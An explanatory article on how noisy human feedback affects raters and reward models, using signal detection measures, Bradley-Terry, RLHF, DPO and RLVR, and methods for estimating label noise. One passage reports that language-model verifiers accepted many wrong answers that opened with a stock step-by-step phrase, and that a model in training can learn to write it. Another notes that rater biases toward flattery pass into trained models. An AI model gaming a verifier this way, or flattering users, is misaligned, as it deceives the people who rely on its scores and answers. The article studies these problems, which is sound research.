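# How noisy human feedback affects the ability of raters and trained models to tell good from bad

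## What noisy feedback is, and the three things it can change

Noisy feedback is feedback that is sometimes wrong. Teachers, supervisors and automatic checkers all give it, and both people and machine-learning models learn from it. It matters most when the learner's job is to judge, such as a person who checks a language model's answers or a model whose scores determine which answers another model learns to give. Training on wrong corrections may make a learner worse at telling good from bad.

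Suppose a rater, a person who judges answers, is learning to flag faulty ones. After each practice answer, a trainer tells her whether she should have flagged it, but he is wrong a quarter of the time. She then judges 400 new answers without help, 200 of them faulty and 200 sound. With flawless feedback, she would have flagged 160 of the faulty answers and 40 of the sound ones. The invented numbers below illustrate three possible results of the noisy training.

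| Effect of the noisy feedback | Faulty answers flagged (of 200) | Sound answers flagged (of 200) | Correct judgements (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 320 |
| She flags more | 196 | 129 | 267 |
| She separates worse | 133 | 67 | 266 |

The rater who flags more and the rater who separates worse have the same score in the right-hand column, 267 correct, but they need different treatment. The rater who flags more still sees the difference between faulty and sound answers as clearly as before. She now needs less suspicion to flag an answer, and an instruction to flag less could bring her back to 320. Her threshold could also have moved the other way, so that she flagged 71 faulty answers and 4 sound ones, again with 267 correct. An instruction to flag more or less doesn't help the rater who separates worse, because faulty and sound answers have come to look more alike to her.

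Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology and statistics, has a name for each of these quantities. It describes a judge who answers "yes" whenever the evidence about an item exceeds a threshold, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same description to language models. Sensitivity is how much the evidence differs between faulty and sound items. The criterion is where the judge puts the threshold. Moving the criterion affects all items alike, so it cannot make sound answers look more suspect than faulty ones. When sound answers do look more suspect, the evidence is reversed, as Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* for several language models asked whether a human or an AI had written a text.

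Noisy feedback can also change whom the rater agrees with. The *true label* of an item is the correct answer by some standard independent of the feedback. The *feedback label* is what the trainer tells the learner. The flip rate, ε, is the share of feedback labels that are the reverse of the true label, here 0.25. If the trainer had also labelled the 400 test answers, with the same share of errors, a rater who judged every answer correctly would agree with him on 300 of them. A rater who had learned his mistakes might agree with him on all 400 but be right about only 300. Anyone who scored the raters against the trainer's labels, which are often the only ones available, would rate the second above the first, even though the first is more accurate.

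### How the same errors reach a language model

Developers of language models mostly collect human feedback as comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one that seems better. The prompt, the "chosen" response and the "rejected" response together form a *preference pair*. The true label is the response that really is better, and the feedback label is the one the rater marked. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses can be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the pair if the chosen one is less wrong. Some projects let raters express degrees of preference on a scale of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce the answer to a choice between the two responses before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

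A *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score for that response. Developers usually build it from a language model and fit it to preference pairs, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between scores is meaningful. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4 is neither good nor bad in itself. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either response. The chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is 73% if the scores differ by 1 and 95% if they differ by 3.

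The formula therefore already allows for some noise. Raters who follow it pick the lower-scoring response 27% of the time at a lead of 1 and 5% of the time at a lead of 3, so their errors are concentrated on close calls. It doesn't account for a rater who errs just as often on obvious pairs. Training minimises the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the label on an obvious pair is reversed. At a lead of 3, the penalty is 0.05 for the correct label and 3.05 for the reversed one, so the reversed label has a strong effect on the scores.

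*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of the rater. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that score high, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. A rater's error therefore affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

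*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The score of a response is, up to a scaling factor, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. A pair gets more weight in training the more strongly the model's scores contradict its label. This is sensible when the label is correct, but when the label is reversed on a pair that the model already orders well, the rule gives heavy weight to the error.

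*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise. No rater is involved at this step, but the automatic checks are sometimes wrong too.

### Four kinds of noise

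*Random noise* affects every item with the same probability, whatever its content. For example, a trainer might accidentally tick the wrong box on one form in twenty. Machine-learning researchers also call this symmetric or uniform noise.

In *class-dependent noise*, the probability of an error depends only on the true label. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers come close to this. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the answers these checkers accept are very likely to be correct, but the checkers may reject correct answers written in an unusual format or an equivalent algebraic form. A correct answer is therefore more likely to be mislabeled than an incorrect one. The risk also depends on the format, so a single error rate for all correct answers is an average over formats.

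*Item-dependent noise* varies with the item being labelled. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example, since the quality or difficulty of an image determines how reliable its label is. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) considers this kind of noise better suited than simpler kinds to modelling real annotation errors. However, the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most algorithms at the time assumed errors were independent of the item, because item-dependent noise is complex to model.

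A *systematic error* is an item-dependent error that follows a recognisable feature, so a learner can learn it. Some RLVR systems use a language model as the checker, and Cai and colleagues cite studies in which such judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model in training can learn to write that phrase. Whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on the learner, because errors that follow a feature the learner cannot detect are, for practical purposes, scattered.

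### Why a learner can end up better than its feedback, or no better

The rater unharmed by the noise judged 80% of the answers correctly, although her trainer was right only 75% of the time. This is possible because scattered errors cancel. Suppose she repeatedly meets the same fault, say a misplaced decimal point, and each correction independently has a 25% chance of being wrong. The majority of eleven corrections is then wrong about 3.4% of the time, and the majority of twenty-one about 0.6%. Any learner who draws a general rule from many examples does something similar to taking a majority, even without counting votes.

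Cai and colleagues put the same point into algebra for RLVR. Let a checker accept an incorrect answer with probability ρ₀ and reject a correct one with probability ρ₁. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and an incorrect one earns ρ₀, so the gap between them is

(1 − ρ₁) − ρ₀ = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

where a perfect checker would give a gap of 1. If both probabilities are one quarter, the gap is one half. Correct answers still earn more, and training still pushes in the right direction, only more weakly.

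Cai and colleagues nevertheless warn that a model trained on the uncorrected reward will learn from the checker's mistakes. Based on their own formula, this seems too strong when the two probabilities are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, because such errors shrink the gap but never reverse it. The smaller gap can still leave a model worse off after a training run of fixed length. The warning is more justified when the probabilities vary with content, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge happens in real systems.

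For errors to cancel out, the learner must also generalise, because one that memorises each correction will memorise the wrong ones too. Lambert reports that developers of reward models most commonly go through their data only once to avoid overfitting, where a model fits chance features of its training examples.

Now suppose the trainer's errors form a pattern. Of 400 practice answers, 200 are faulty, and half of the faulty ones are long. The trainer passes every long answer as sound and judges every short one correctly. The flip rate is still one quarter, but repetition no longer helps, because the corrections on eleven long faulty answers would all be wrong. The rater reasonably concludes that long answers are sound. On new answers of the same mix, she flags only the 100 short faulty ones. She is right about 300 of 400, as often as her trainer, and agrees with him every time. More practice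 of this kind would only make her more confident. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) states the general point in its title, that the number of wrong labels matters less than which answers they fall on.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion* gives a condition that separates the two cases. For items of any given description, the probability that a positive item is labeled negative and the probability that a negative item is labeled positive must add up to less than 1. Labels that meet this condition carry information about every kind of item, which is a stronger requirement than being right on average. The trainer who passes all long answers doesn't meet it. He labels every long answer "sound", so he mislabels all the flawed ones and none of the sound ones, and the two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

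Noise on difficult items can meet the condition and still cause many errors. If two responses are so close that raters pick the worse one 45% of the time, even the majority of twenty-one independent votes is wrong in nearly a third of cases. With enough votes the majority would almost always be right, which is not true for the long answers.

Human preference data contain such patterns. Lambert lists preferences for long responses, certain formatting, attractive openings, and responses that flatter users or echo their beliefs, and he warns that these biases pass easily into the final model. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than flattery, because flattery reflects human weaknesses that writers of labelling instructions often do not think to mention.

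## Measuring sensitivity, threshold and agreement with the feedback

To measure how noisy feedback affected a rater, an evaluator needs test items that the rater didn't see in training, with labels that don't come from the feedback. Several experts can supply the labels, or the evaluator can plant the faults herself. The set must contain both faulty and sound answers. If a rater flags all of 50 faulty answers, the evaluator needs her responses to sound answers to tell whether she is an excellent judge or flags everything. The rater gets no feedback during the test, so that she doesn't keep learning. The evaluator also needs a comparison, either the rater's own results on equally difficult items before training or those of a second rater who trained on correct labels.

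A yes or no doesn't show how sure the judge was, so a graded answer is better, such as a rating on a ten-point scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty". With a language model, the evaluator can calculate the grade from the probabilities of the possible answers. Laubrock used the difference between a model's log probabilities of answering "AI" and "human". He asked each question twice, with the two options in either order, and averaged the results. He also recorded the combined probability of the two answers and left out of his statistical comparisons any condition where it was below 30%, because the model would mostly have produced something other than an answer.

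### Hits, false alarms and the two formulas

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that she flags. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity and criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, one for faulty answers and one for sound answers. d′ is the distance between their peaks, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. c is negative for a judge who flags readily and positive for one who is reluctant to flag.

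The table applies the formulas to an invented judge before training and after two kinds of training. The last column assumes equal numbers of faulty and sound answers.

| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .84 | .16 | 1.99 | 0 | 84% |
| After training A | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −.49 | 81% |
| After training B | .69 | .31 | .99 | 0 | 69% |

After training A, z(H) is 1.476 and z(F) is −0.496. The difference, which measures the judge's sensitivity, is 1.97, almost the same as before, but her threshold has moved by half a standard deviation, so she flags more readily. Training B halved her sensitivity and left her threshold unchanged.

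With 200 faulty and 200 sound answers, the 95% margin of error for a d′ of 1.99 is about ±0.3. With 50 of each, it is about ±0.6. Even the smaller test would detect the fall to .99, but it could easily miss a fall to 1.6. These margins assume that the items are independent. Several of Laubrock's texts derived from the same original, so he resampled whole groups of related texts to estimate his uncertainty.

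Errors in the test labels lower the measured sensitivity. If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, the judge with a true d′ of 1.99 appears to have a d′ of 1.73. If the evaluator uses the noisy feedback itself as the test labels, and a quarter of it is wrong, the measured d′ drops to .88. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that training had greatly reduced the judge's sensitivity, although it had done no harm.

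A criterion other than zero can be the right one. Locke and Robinson explain that the best criterion depends on how common each kind of item is and how bad each kind of error is. If only one answer in ten is faulty and both errors are equally bad, the best c for a judge with d′ = 1.99 is ln(9)/1.99, or 1.10. She then flags only 46% of the faulty answers but is right about 93% of all answers, compared with 84% at c = 0. If missing a faulty answer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best c returns to zero. The evaluator has to decide which criterion the job requires before calling a shift harmful.

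A preference for one answer word also affects c. Some of the language models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* appeared biased against acting mainly because they were biased towards the word "No". Rewording the question so that "No" meant acting revealed this. An evaluator can check for the same bias in people by asking "Is this answer faulty?" for half of the items and "Is this answer sound?" for the rest.

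### AUC

The area under the curve (AUC) uses the judge's suspicion ratings directly. It is the probability that the judge gives a random faulty answer a higher rating than a random sound one. The evaluator computes it by comparing every faulty answer with every sound one, counting 1 if the faulty answer has the higher rating and ½ for a tie. Suppose three faulty answers have ratings of 9, 6 and 4, and three sound ones have ratings of 6, 3 and 1. The 9 is higher than all three sound ratings, which counts as 3. The 6 is higher than two and ties with one, which counts as 2½, and the 4 is higher than two, which counts as 2. The total is 7½ out of a possible 9, so the AUC is .83.

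The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. If the judge became more suspicious and raised every rating by one point, the order of the ratings would stay the same, and so would the AUC. A value of .5 is chance, and a value below .5 means that sound answers tend to look more suspect to the judge than faulty ones. To draw the curve, the evaluator treats each step of the rating scale as a possible threshold and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one.

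If the two bell curves have equal width, d′ = √2·z(AUC). The judge would have an AUC of about .92 before training and about .76 after training B. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC this way, which let him measure the sensitivity of models that nearly always gave the same yes-or-no answer.

### Agreement with the feedback, and the test for copied errors

To measure agreement, the evaluator takes items that the learner did not train on, asks the trainer to label them as he usually would, and counts how often the learner's answers match. If the trainer's errors are random, the two match whenever both are right or both are wrong:

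agreement = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

Here a is the share of the learner's answers that are correct, and ε is the flip rate. With a = .84 and ε = .25, agreement is .63 + .04 = .67.

The formula also shows how poorly agreement separates good judges from bad ones. In the example, training B lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 84% to 69%. Agreement would fall by only half as much, from 67% to 59.5%, because each one-point change in accuracy changes agreement by 1 − 2ε points.

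If the trainer's errors are random, no judge, not even a perfect one, can agree with his feedback more than 1 − ε of the time in the long run, which here is 75%. To do better, she would have to answer wrongly on just the items where he will be wrong, and she cannot tell from the items which those are. More generally, a judge best matches a trainer on any recognisable kind of item by giving the true answer if he is usually right about that kind and the false answer if he is usually wrong. Agreement can therefore rise above 1 − ε only if the trainer is wrong more than half the time on some kind of item and the judge has learned to recognise that kind. This happened with the trainer who passed every long answer.

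The items must be new to the learner, because a learner who had memorised her practice items would match the trainer on all of them, whatever kind of noise he produced. The excess must also be larger than chance would produce. On 400 items, a perfect judge facing random errors will quite often reach 77% agreement, but will reach 80% only about once in a hundred tests.

A learner whose agreement with the trainer is below the ceiling may still have copied some of his errors. Suppose she errs on 16% of the items that he labelled correctly and on 40% of those that he mislabelled. She is right 78% of the time and agrees with him 73% of the time, just under the ceiling. If his errors were random, a learner with the same accuracy would agree with him only 64% of the time. Where trusted labels exist for the same items, comparing her two error rates is more informative. They should be about equal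 if his errors are random, and a much higher rate on the items that he mislabelled suggests that she shares his errors.

A rater may make the same errors as the trainer because the rater learned them from the feedback, or because some items are hard for everyone. The evaluator can separate these explanations by testing the rater before training, or by testing another rater who trained on correct labels. Difficulty explains any overlap in errors that already appears in these tests, but if the overlap appears only after the noisy training, the feedback is the more likely cause.

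### Judging pairs

A rater who must choose the better of two responses has no threshold for saying yes, but may still favour the response in a particular position. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes this position bias from criterion bias, which can affect judgments of single items.

Without position bias, sensitivity follows from the proportion of correct choices:

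d′ = √2·z(proportion correct)

The √2 is there because the rater compares two noisy impressions, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, give about 76% correct as the rate for a d′ of 1. The judge with d′ = 1.99, who judges about 84% of single answers correctly, would judge about 92% of pairs correctly when each pair contains one faulty and one sound answer. An evaluator can therefore compare percentages from the two kinds of test only after converting them to d′.

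If the rater favours a position, this formula understates her sensitivity. The remedy is to compute hits and false alarms from the choices, as *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination* did for listeners who compared musical intervals. A hit is choosing the first response when it is better, and a false alarm is choosing the first when the second is better. A rater with H = .92 and F = .50 is right in 71% of pairs, which the simple formula turns into a d′ of .78. Using hits and false alarms, z(.92) − z(.50) = 1.41, which divided by √2 gives a d′ of .99. (The study of musical intervals left out this division, so its values are not on the same scale as d′ from single items.) If noisy training had taught this rater to favour the first response, the simple formula would make part of that habit look like lost sensitivity.

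Language models that judge pairs often have such preferences, which differ from model to model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of 18 judges chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs that it saw in both orders.

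A common precaution is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of the first position, but Liu and colleagues show that it still leaves measured sensitivity too low. They define sensitivity as the increase in the log-odds of preferring a response for each unit by which it is better. For pairs of nearly equal quality, measured sensitivity is about 1 − D² times the true sensitivity, where D is the share of times the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the share of times it picks the second. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has D = .8, so its measured sensitivity is only about 36% of the true value.

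Liu and colleagues instead add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate it for each judge. They tested this correction on prompts they had not used to estimate the position preferences. It raised the slope for 14 of the 15 judges that could be compared, and Llama-4-Scout's slope rose from .36 to .67. The judge that almost always chose the first response still had a slope of zero, because its choices contained very little information about anything other than position.

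*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) warns that two presentations of the same pair are not independent observations, and that treating them as such doubles the apparent sample size. Its procedure counts each pair once and separately lists the pairs where the verdict changes with the order or either verdict is a tie.

The forced-choice formula does not apply if raters may also answer "neither". Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, studied tasks in which a signal could appear in one of several places or not at all. In their simulations, analyses that ignored the subject's preference for some options over others systematically misestimated sensitivity. They recommend a model with a separate criterion for each place. An evaluator who wants to use the simple formula should require raters to pick one of the options rather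 than allow "neither".

### Lapses, ceilings and answers that never vary

A rater who stops paying attention looks much like one who has lost sensitivity. If the judge with d′ = 1.99 tosses a coin on a fifth of the items, her hit rate drops to .77 and her false-alarm rate rises to .23, so her d′ falls to 1.49. If she does so on 44% of the items, her result almost exactly matches that of training B. Raters who find out that their feedback is unreliable might well stop trying, so the evaluator should include some items with obvious faults to tell the two problems apart. The rater who tosses a coin on 44% of items will miss 22% of even these, whereas an attentive rater who has become worse at judging subtle differences should still catch nearly all of them.

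When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, its z is infinite. The usual log-linear correction adds ½ to the number of flagged answers and 1 to the total number of answers, separately for the faulty and the sound ones. A judge who flags 50 of 50 faulty answers then gets a hit rate of 50.5/51, or .990, and one who flags 200 of 200 gets .998. With the same false-alarm rate of .16, the first has a d′ of 3.33 and the second 3.80, although both flagged every faulty answer. Test sets should therefore be the same size before and after training. Laubrock capped the AUC according to the number of texts, which similarly limited d′ to 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements. A loss of sensitivity can go unnoticed near such a limit, and using harder items is a better solution than any correction.

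If a judge gives the same answer to every item, the hit and false-alarm rates are equal and d′ is zero or, without the correction, undefined. She may still see a difference between the items. Her threshold may be so extreme that no item crosses it, while her graded answers still rank the faulty items above the sound ones. The AUC will show this ranking, but c will be of little use. Laubrock notes that when a model gives one answer to at least 98% of texts, c is close to its limit and can hardly change.

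### Unequal variances and the temperature experiment

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, moving the threshold also changes d′. Suppose the evidence for sound answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for faulty answers has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. A judge with her threshold at 0 has H = .88 and F = .50, so her d′ is 1.20. If she moves the threshold to 2, she has H = .50 and F = .02, and her d′ is 2.00. An evaluator would conclude that her sensitivity had greatly improved, although only her threshold had changed.

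Graded answers reveal the problem. The evaluator computes H and F at every step of the rating scale and plots z(H) against z(F). The points fall on a line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation for sound answers divided by that for faulty ones. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and the example gives .6. A measure called d_a takes the slope into account:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

In the example, d_a is 1.46 at both thresholds. *Visual processing*, a study of conscious vision, used d_a for this reason and notes that it equals d′ when the widths are equal.

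Language models can depart far from equal widths. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found slopes between .52 and .84 for three models with seven to eight billion parameters. (His formula for d_a multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by s, which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio.) Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less probable words. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the model's evidence that the answer was correct. Before collecting the data, he registered the prediction that temperature would move the criterion and leave the AUC unchanged, much as rewards for saying "yes" do in experiments with people.

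Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting increased the AUC by .071 to .146, depending on the model and the set of questions, and moved c from about −2.88 towards −1.40. Yet the models gave fewer correct answers. For Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, on one set of questions, the AUC rose from .751 to .857 while the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes this to temperature changing the answers themselves. A person in a perception experiment sees the same stimuli whatever her threshold, but here each temperature produced a new set of answers to be told apart, and higher temperatures spread out their log-probabilities. The AUC therefore rose without the models having learned anything. The same problem would arise if an evaluator tested a language model on its own answers before and after noisy training, so both tests should use one fixed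 set of answers.

A manual check of 1,200 answers also found that the automatic scoring had missed 30.1% of the correct ones. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures alike because the same questions lead to the same wordy answers. His argument is hard to reconcile with his finding that temperature changes the answers, although his results changed little when he varied how strict the scoring was.

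Cacioli also compared Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning, at a temperature of 1. He concludes that the tuning mainly shifted the criterion, because on one set of questions c differed by .48 while d_a was almost the same, 1.39 with tuning and 1.45 without. But the AUC was .773 with tuning and .836 without, which suggests some difference in sensitivity too. d_a and the AUC disagreed more for Mistral-7B, where d_a was 1.97 but the AUC of .713 corresponds to a d′ of only about .80. Cacioli attributes the inflated d_a to rating steps that contained too few answers, and he considers the AUC more robust because it doesn't assume bell curves. When the two disagree like this, an evaluator has good reason to rely on the AUC and to treat any claim that only the criterion moved as unproven.

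## Finding out what kind of noise the feedback contains, and how much

Sensitivity, criterion and agreement with the feedback describe the learner. To predict the effect of training or choose a remedy, a developer must also know how many feedback labels are wrong, and on which items. She rarely has the true labels, so she looks for disagreements between raters, between two answers from the same rater on the same item, or between the raters' labels and those of an expert or a model. Each comparison misses some errors.

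### Agreement between raters

Suppose two raters choose the better response in the same pairs. Both have the flip rate ε, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε²:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = ½[1 − √(2 · agreement − 1)]

If the raters agree on 72% of pairs, the square root is .66 and ε is about .17. If they agree on 63%, ε is about .25. The equation also has a second solution in each case, .83 and .75, for raters who are wrong more often than right. The developer therefore needs some other reason to believe that the raters are mostly right. The estimate is also imprecise. With 72% agreement on 400 pairs, ε could easily be anywhere from .14 to .20.

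Early reports on preference data found that raters often disagreed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement between raters of about 60% to 70%, which corresponds to flip rates of .28 to .18, and cites 72.6% for OpenAI's labelers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% for comparisons of summaries, or a flip rate of .14. The 72.6% and 76% figures come from projects published in 2022 or earlier, so they are not a guide to current datasets.

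The formula underestimates the flip rate when raters share errors. Suppose both raters wrongly prefer the longer response in 10% of pairs, and each errs independently on 17% of the other pairs. Each rater's true flip rate is then about .25. But they agree on every pair where length misleads them both, so they agree on 75% of pairs overall, and the formula gives a flip rate of .15. Without the shared errors, they would agree on 72% of pairs, and the formula would give .17.

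Differences in difficulty between items also lower the estimate, even if the raters have no bias in common. If half of the pairs are obvious and the raters guess at random on the other half, each rater has a flip rate of .25. They agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula again gives .15. This happens because agreement depends on the average of ε(1 − ε) over the items, which is always lower when ε varies than when every item has the same average ε. Shen and colleagues note that people agree less when the two responses are closer in quality. They also found many more near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, than in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model.

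If raters differ in skill, a third rater makes it possible to tell them apart. For two raters with flip rates ε₁ and ε₂ and independent errors,

(1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) = 2 · agreement − 1

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carl on 66%, and Ben and Carl on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives .48, .32 and .24. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2ε)² = .64, where ε is her flip rate, so ε is .10. The same calculation gives flip rates of .20 for Ben and .30 for Carl. This method still assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

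### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can also show a rater the same pair again later. If the rater's errors are random, the formula for two equal raters applies to her two answers, and 90% agreement with herself implies a flip rate of about .05. Self-agreement is most useful when compared with agreement between raters. If raters agree with themselves on 90% of pairs but with each other on only 72%, random slips explain only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it must come from stable differences between the raters, such as their biases, values or readings of the question.

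*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At least 20 other items should come between an item and its repeat, so that the rater doesn't just remember her answer. That may be enough repeats to catch someone who answers at random, but it's too few to measure a flip rate well. With 20 repeats, an observed agreement of 72% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

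Some raters contradict themselves badly. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people score replies from language models, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They collected 44 cases in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

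Ghafouri and colleagues' broader figures for PRISM don't show it either. One table lists conflicting scores in 19.91% of similar pairs of items, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 54.94%. Both counts match items by their prompts. Of 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, they found that only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater may have had good reason to score two different responses differently.

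Rewording a question tests whether a rater responds to its content or to its phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with data from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which raters in the United States scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored one prompt 100 and the other 0. But the average scores for these two prompts also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that many raters saw a real difference between them.

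Having a rater repeat a comparison cannot reveal errors that she makes every time. A rater who always prefers the longer response will make the same choice each time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same is true of a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on".

### Comparing the labels with an expert's

The developer can measure the flip rate directly by having an expert label a random sample of the items and counting the share of feedback labels that the expert reverses. If the sample has 300 items and the expert reverses 25% of the labels, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The developer can also see where the errors fall, which she can't learn from agreement between raters.

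Suppose that 150 of the 300 items are faulty answers and 150 are sound. Raters passed 60 of the faulty ones and flagged 15 of the sound ones. The error rates are 40% and 10%, which looks like class-dependent noise. The developer then sorts the faulty answers by length and finds that 58 of the 60 errors are among the 75 long ones. The feedback is wrong about 77% of long faulty answers and 3% of short ones, so the error is systematic, which the two overall rates did not show.

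This comparison depends on how accurate the expert is. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its data. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers' flip rate was .37. If the researchers were wrong on 10% of pairs, the formula for unequal raters gives a crowd-worker flip rate of .34, and if both groups were equally accurate, it gives .25. The expert may also share the raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, in which case the comparison misses the errors they both make. Labels based on fact-checking, or on faults the developer planted, avoid much of this problem.

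### Using a model to find suspect labels

Experts are too expensive for a dataset of several hundred thousand items, so developers use models to look for labels that don't fit the rest. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the difference between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For about 25% of the pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater had chosen the answer "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

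To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set, which they sorted by average lead. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest leads, 54.4% of those with leads near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. The results at the two extremes show that the method finds labels GPT-4 would reverse, but they are weak evidence about the kind of noise, because random errors would also collect at the bottom of the ranking. The middle group is more informative. If a random 20% of labels were wrong and GPT-4 were always right, it would agree with about 80% of the labels in that group too. The actual 54.4% suggests that either the raters or GPT-4 were close to guessing on these pairs. In either case, many of the pairs were probably close calls, which is consistent with item-dependent noise.

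In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label if a classifier assigns a high enough probability to a different one.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
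| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, but they are shares of suspect labels. They depend heavily on the classifier, which the description of the method doesn't identify. A classifier that predicted the labels no better than chance would contradict about half of them. The figure for SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, could therefore mean that its labels are almost random or that the classifier was barely better than chance.

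The form of the data may also matter. Pan and colleagues work with reward models that score one response at a time. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain scores for single responses, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. If Cleanlab received these comparisons as separate "chosen" and "rejected" responses, it could flag many correct labels as errors. Suppose someone repeatedly draws two responses at random from the same pool and always labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". A judge who saw only one response from each pair, and knew exactly how good it was, would guess its label correctly only 75% of the time, because a good response is sometimes paired with a better one.

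For HH-RLHF, the flip rate is between 25% and 37% according to the comparison with Anthropic's researchers. The share of doubtful labels is 25% according to the ten reward models and 39% according to Cleanlab. These figures all suggest considerable noise, but they differ too much for a developer to treat any one of them as the flip rate.

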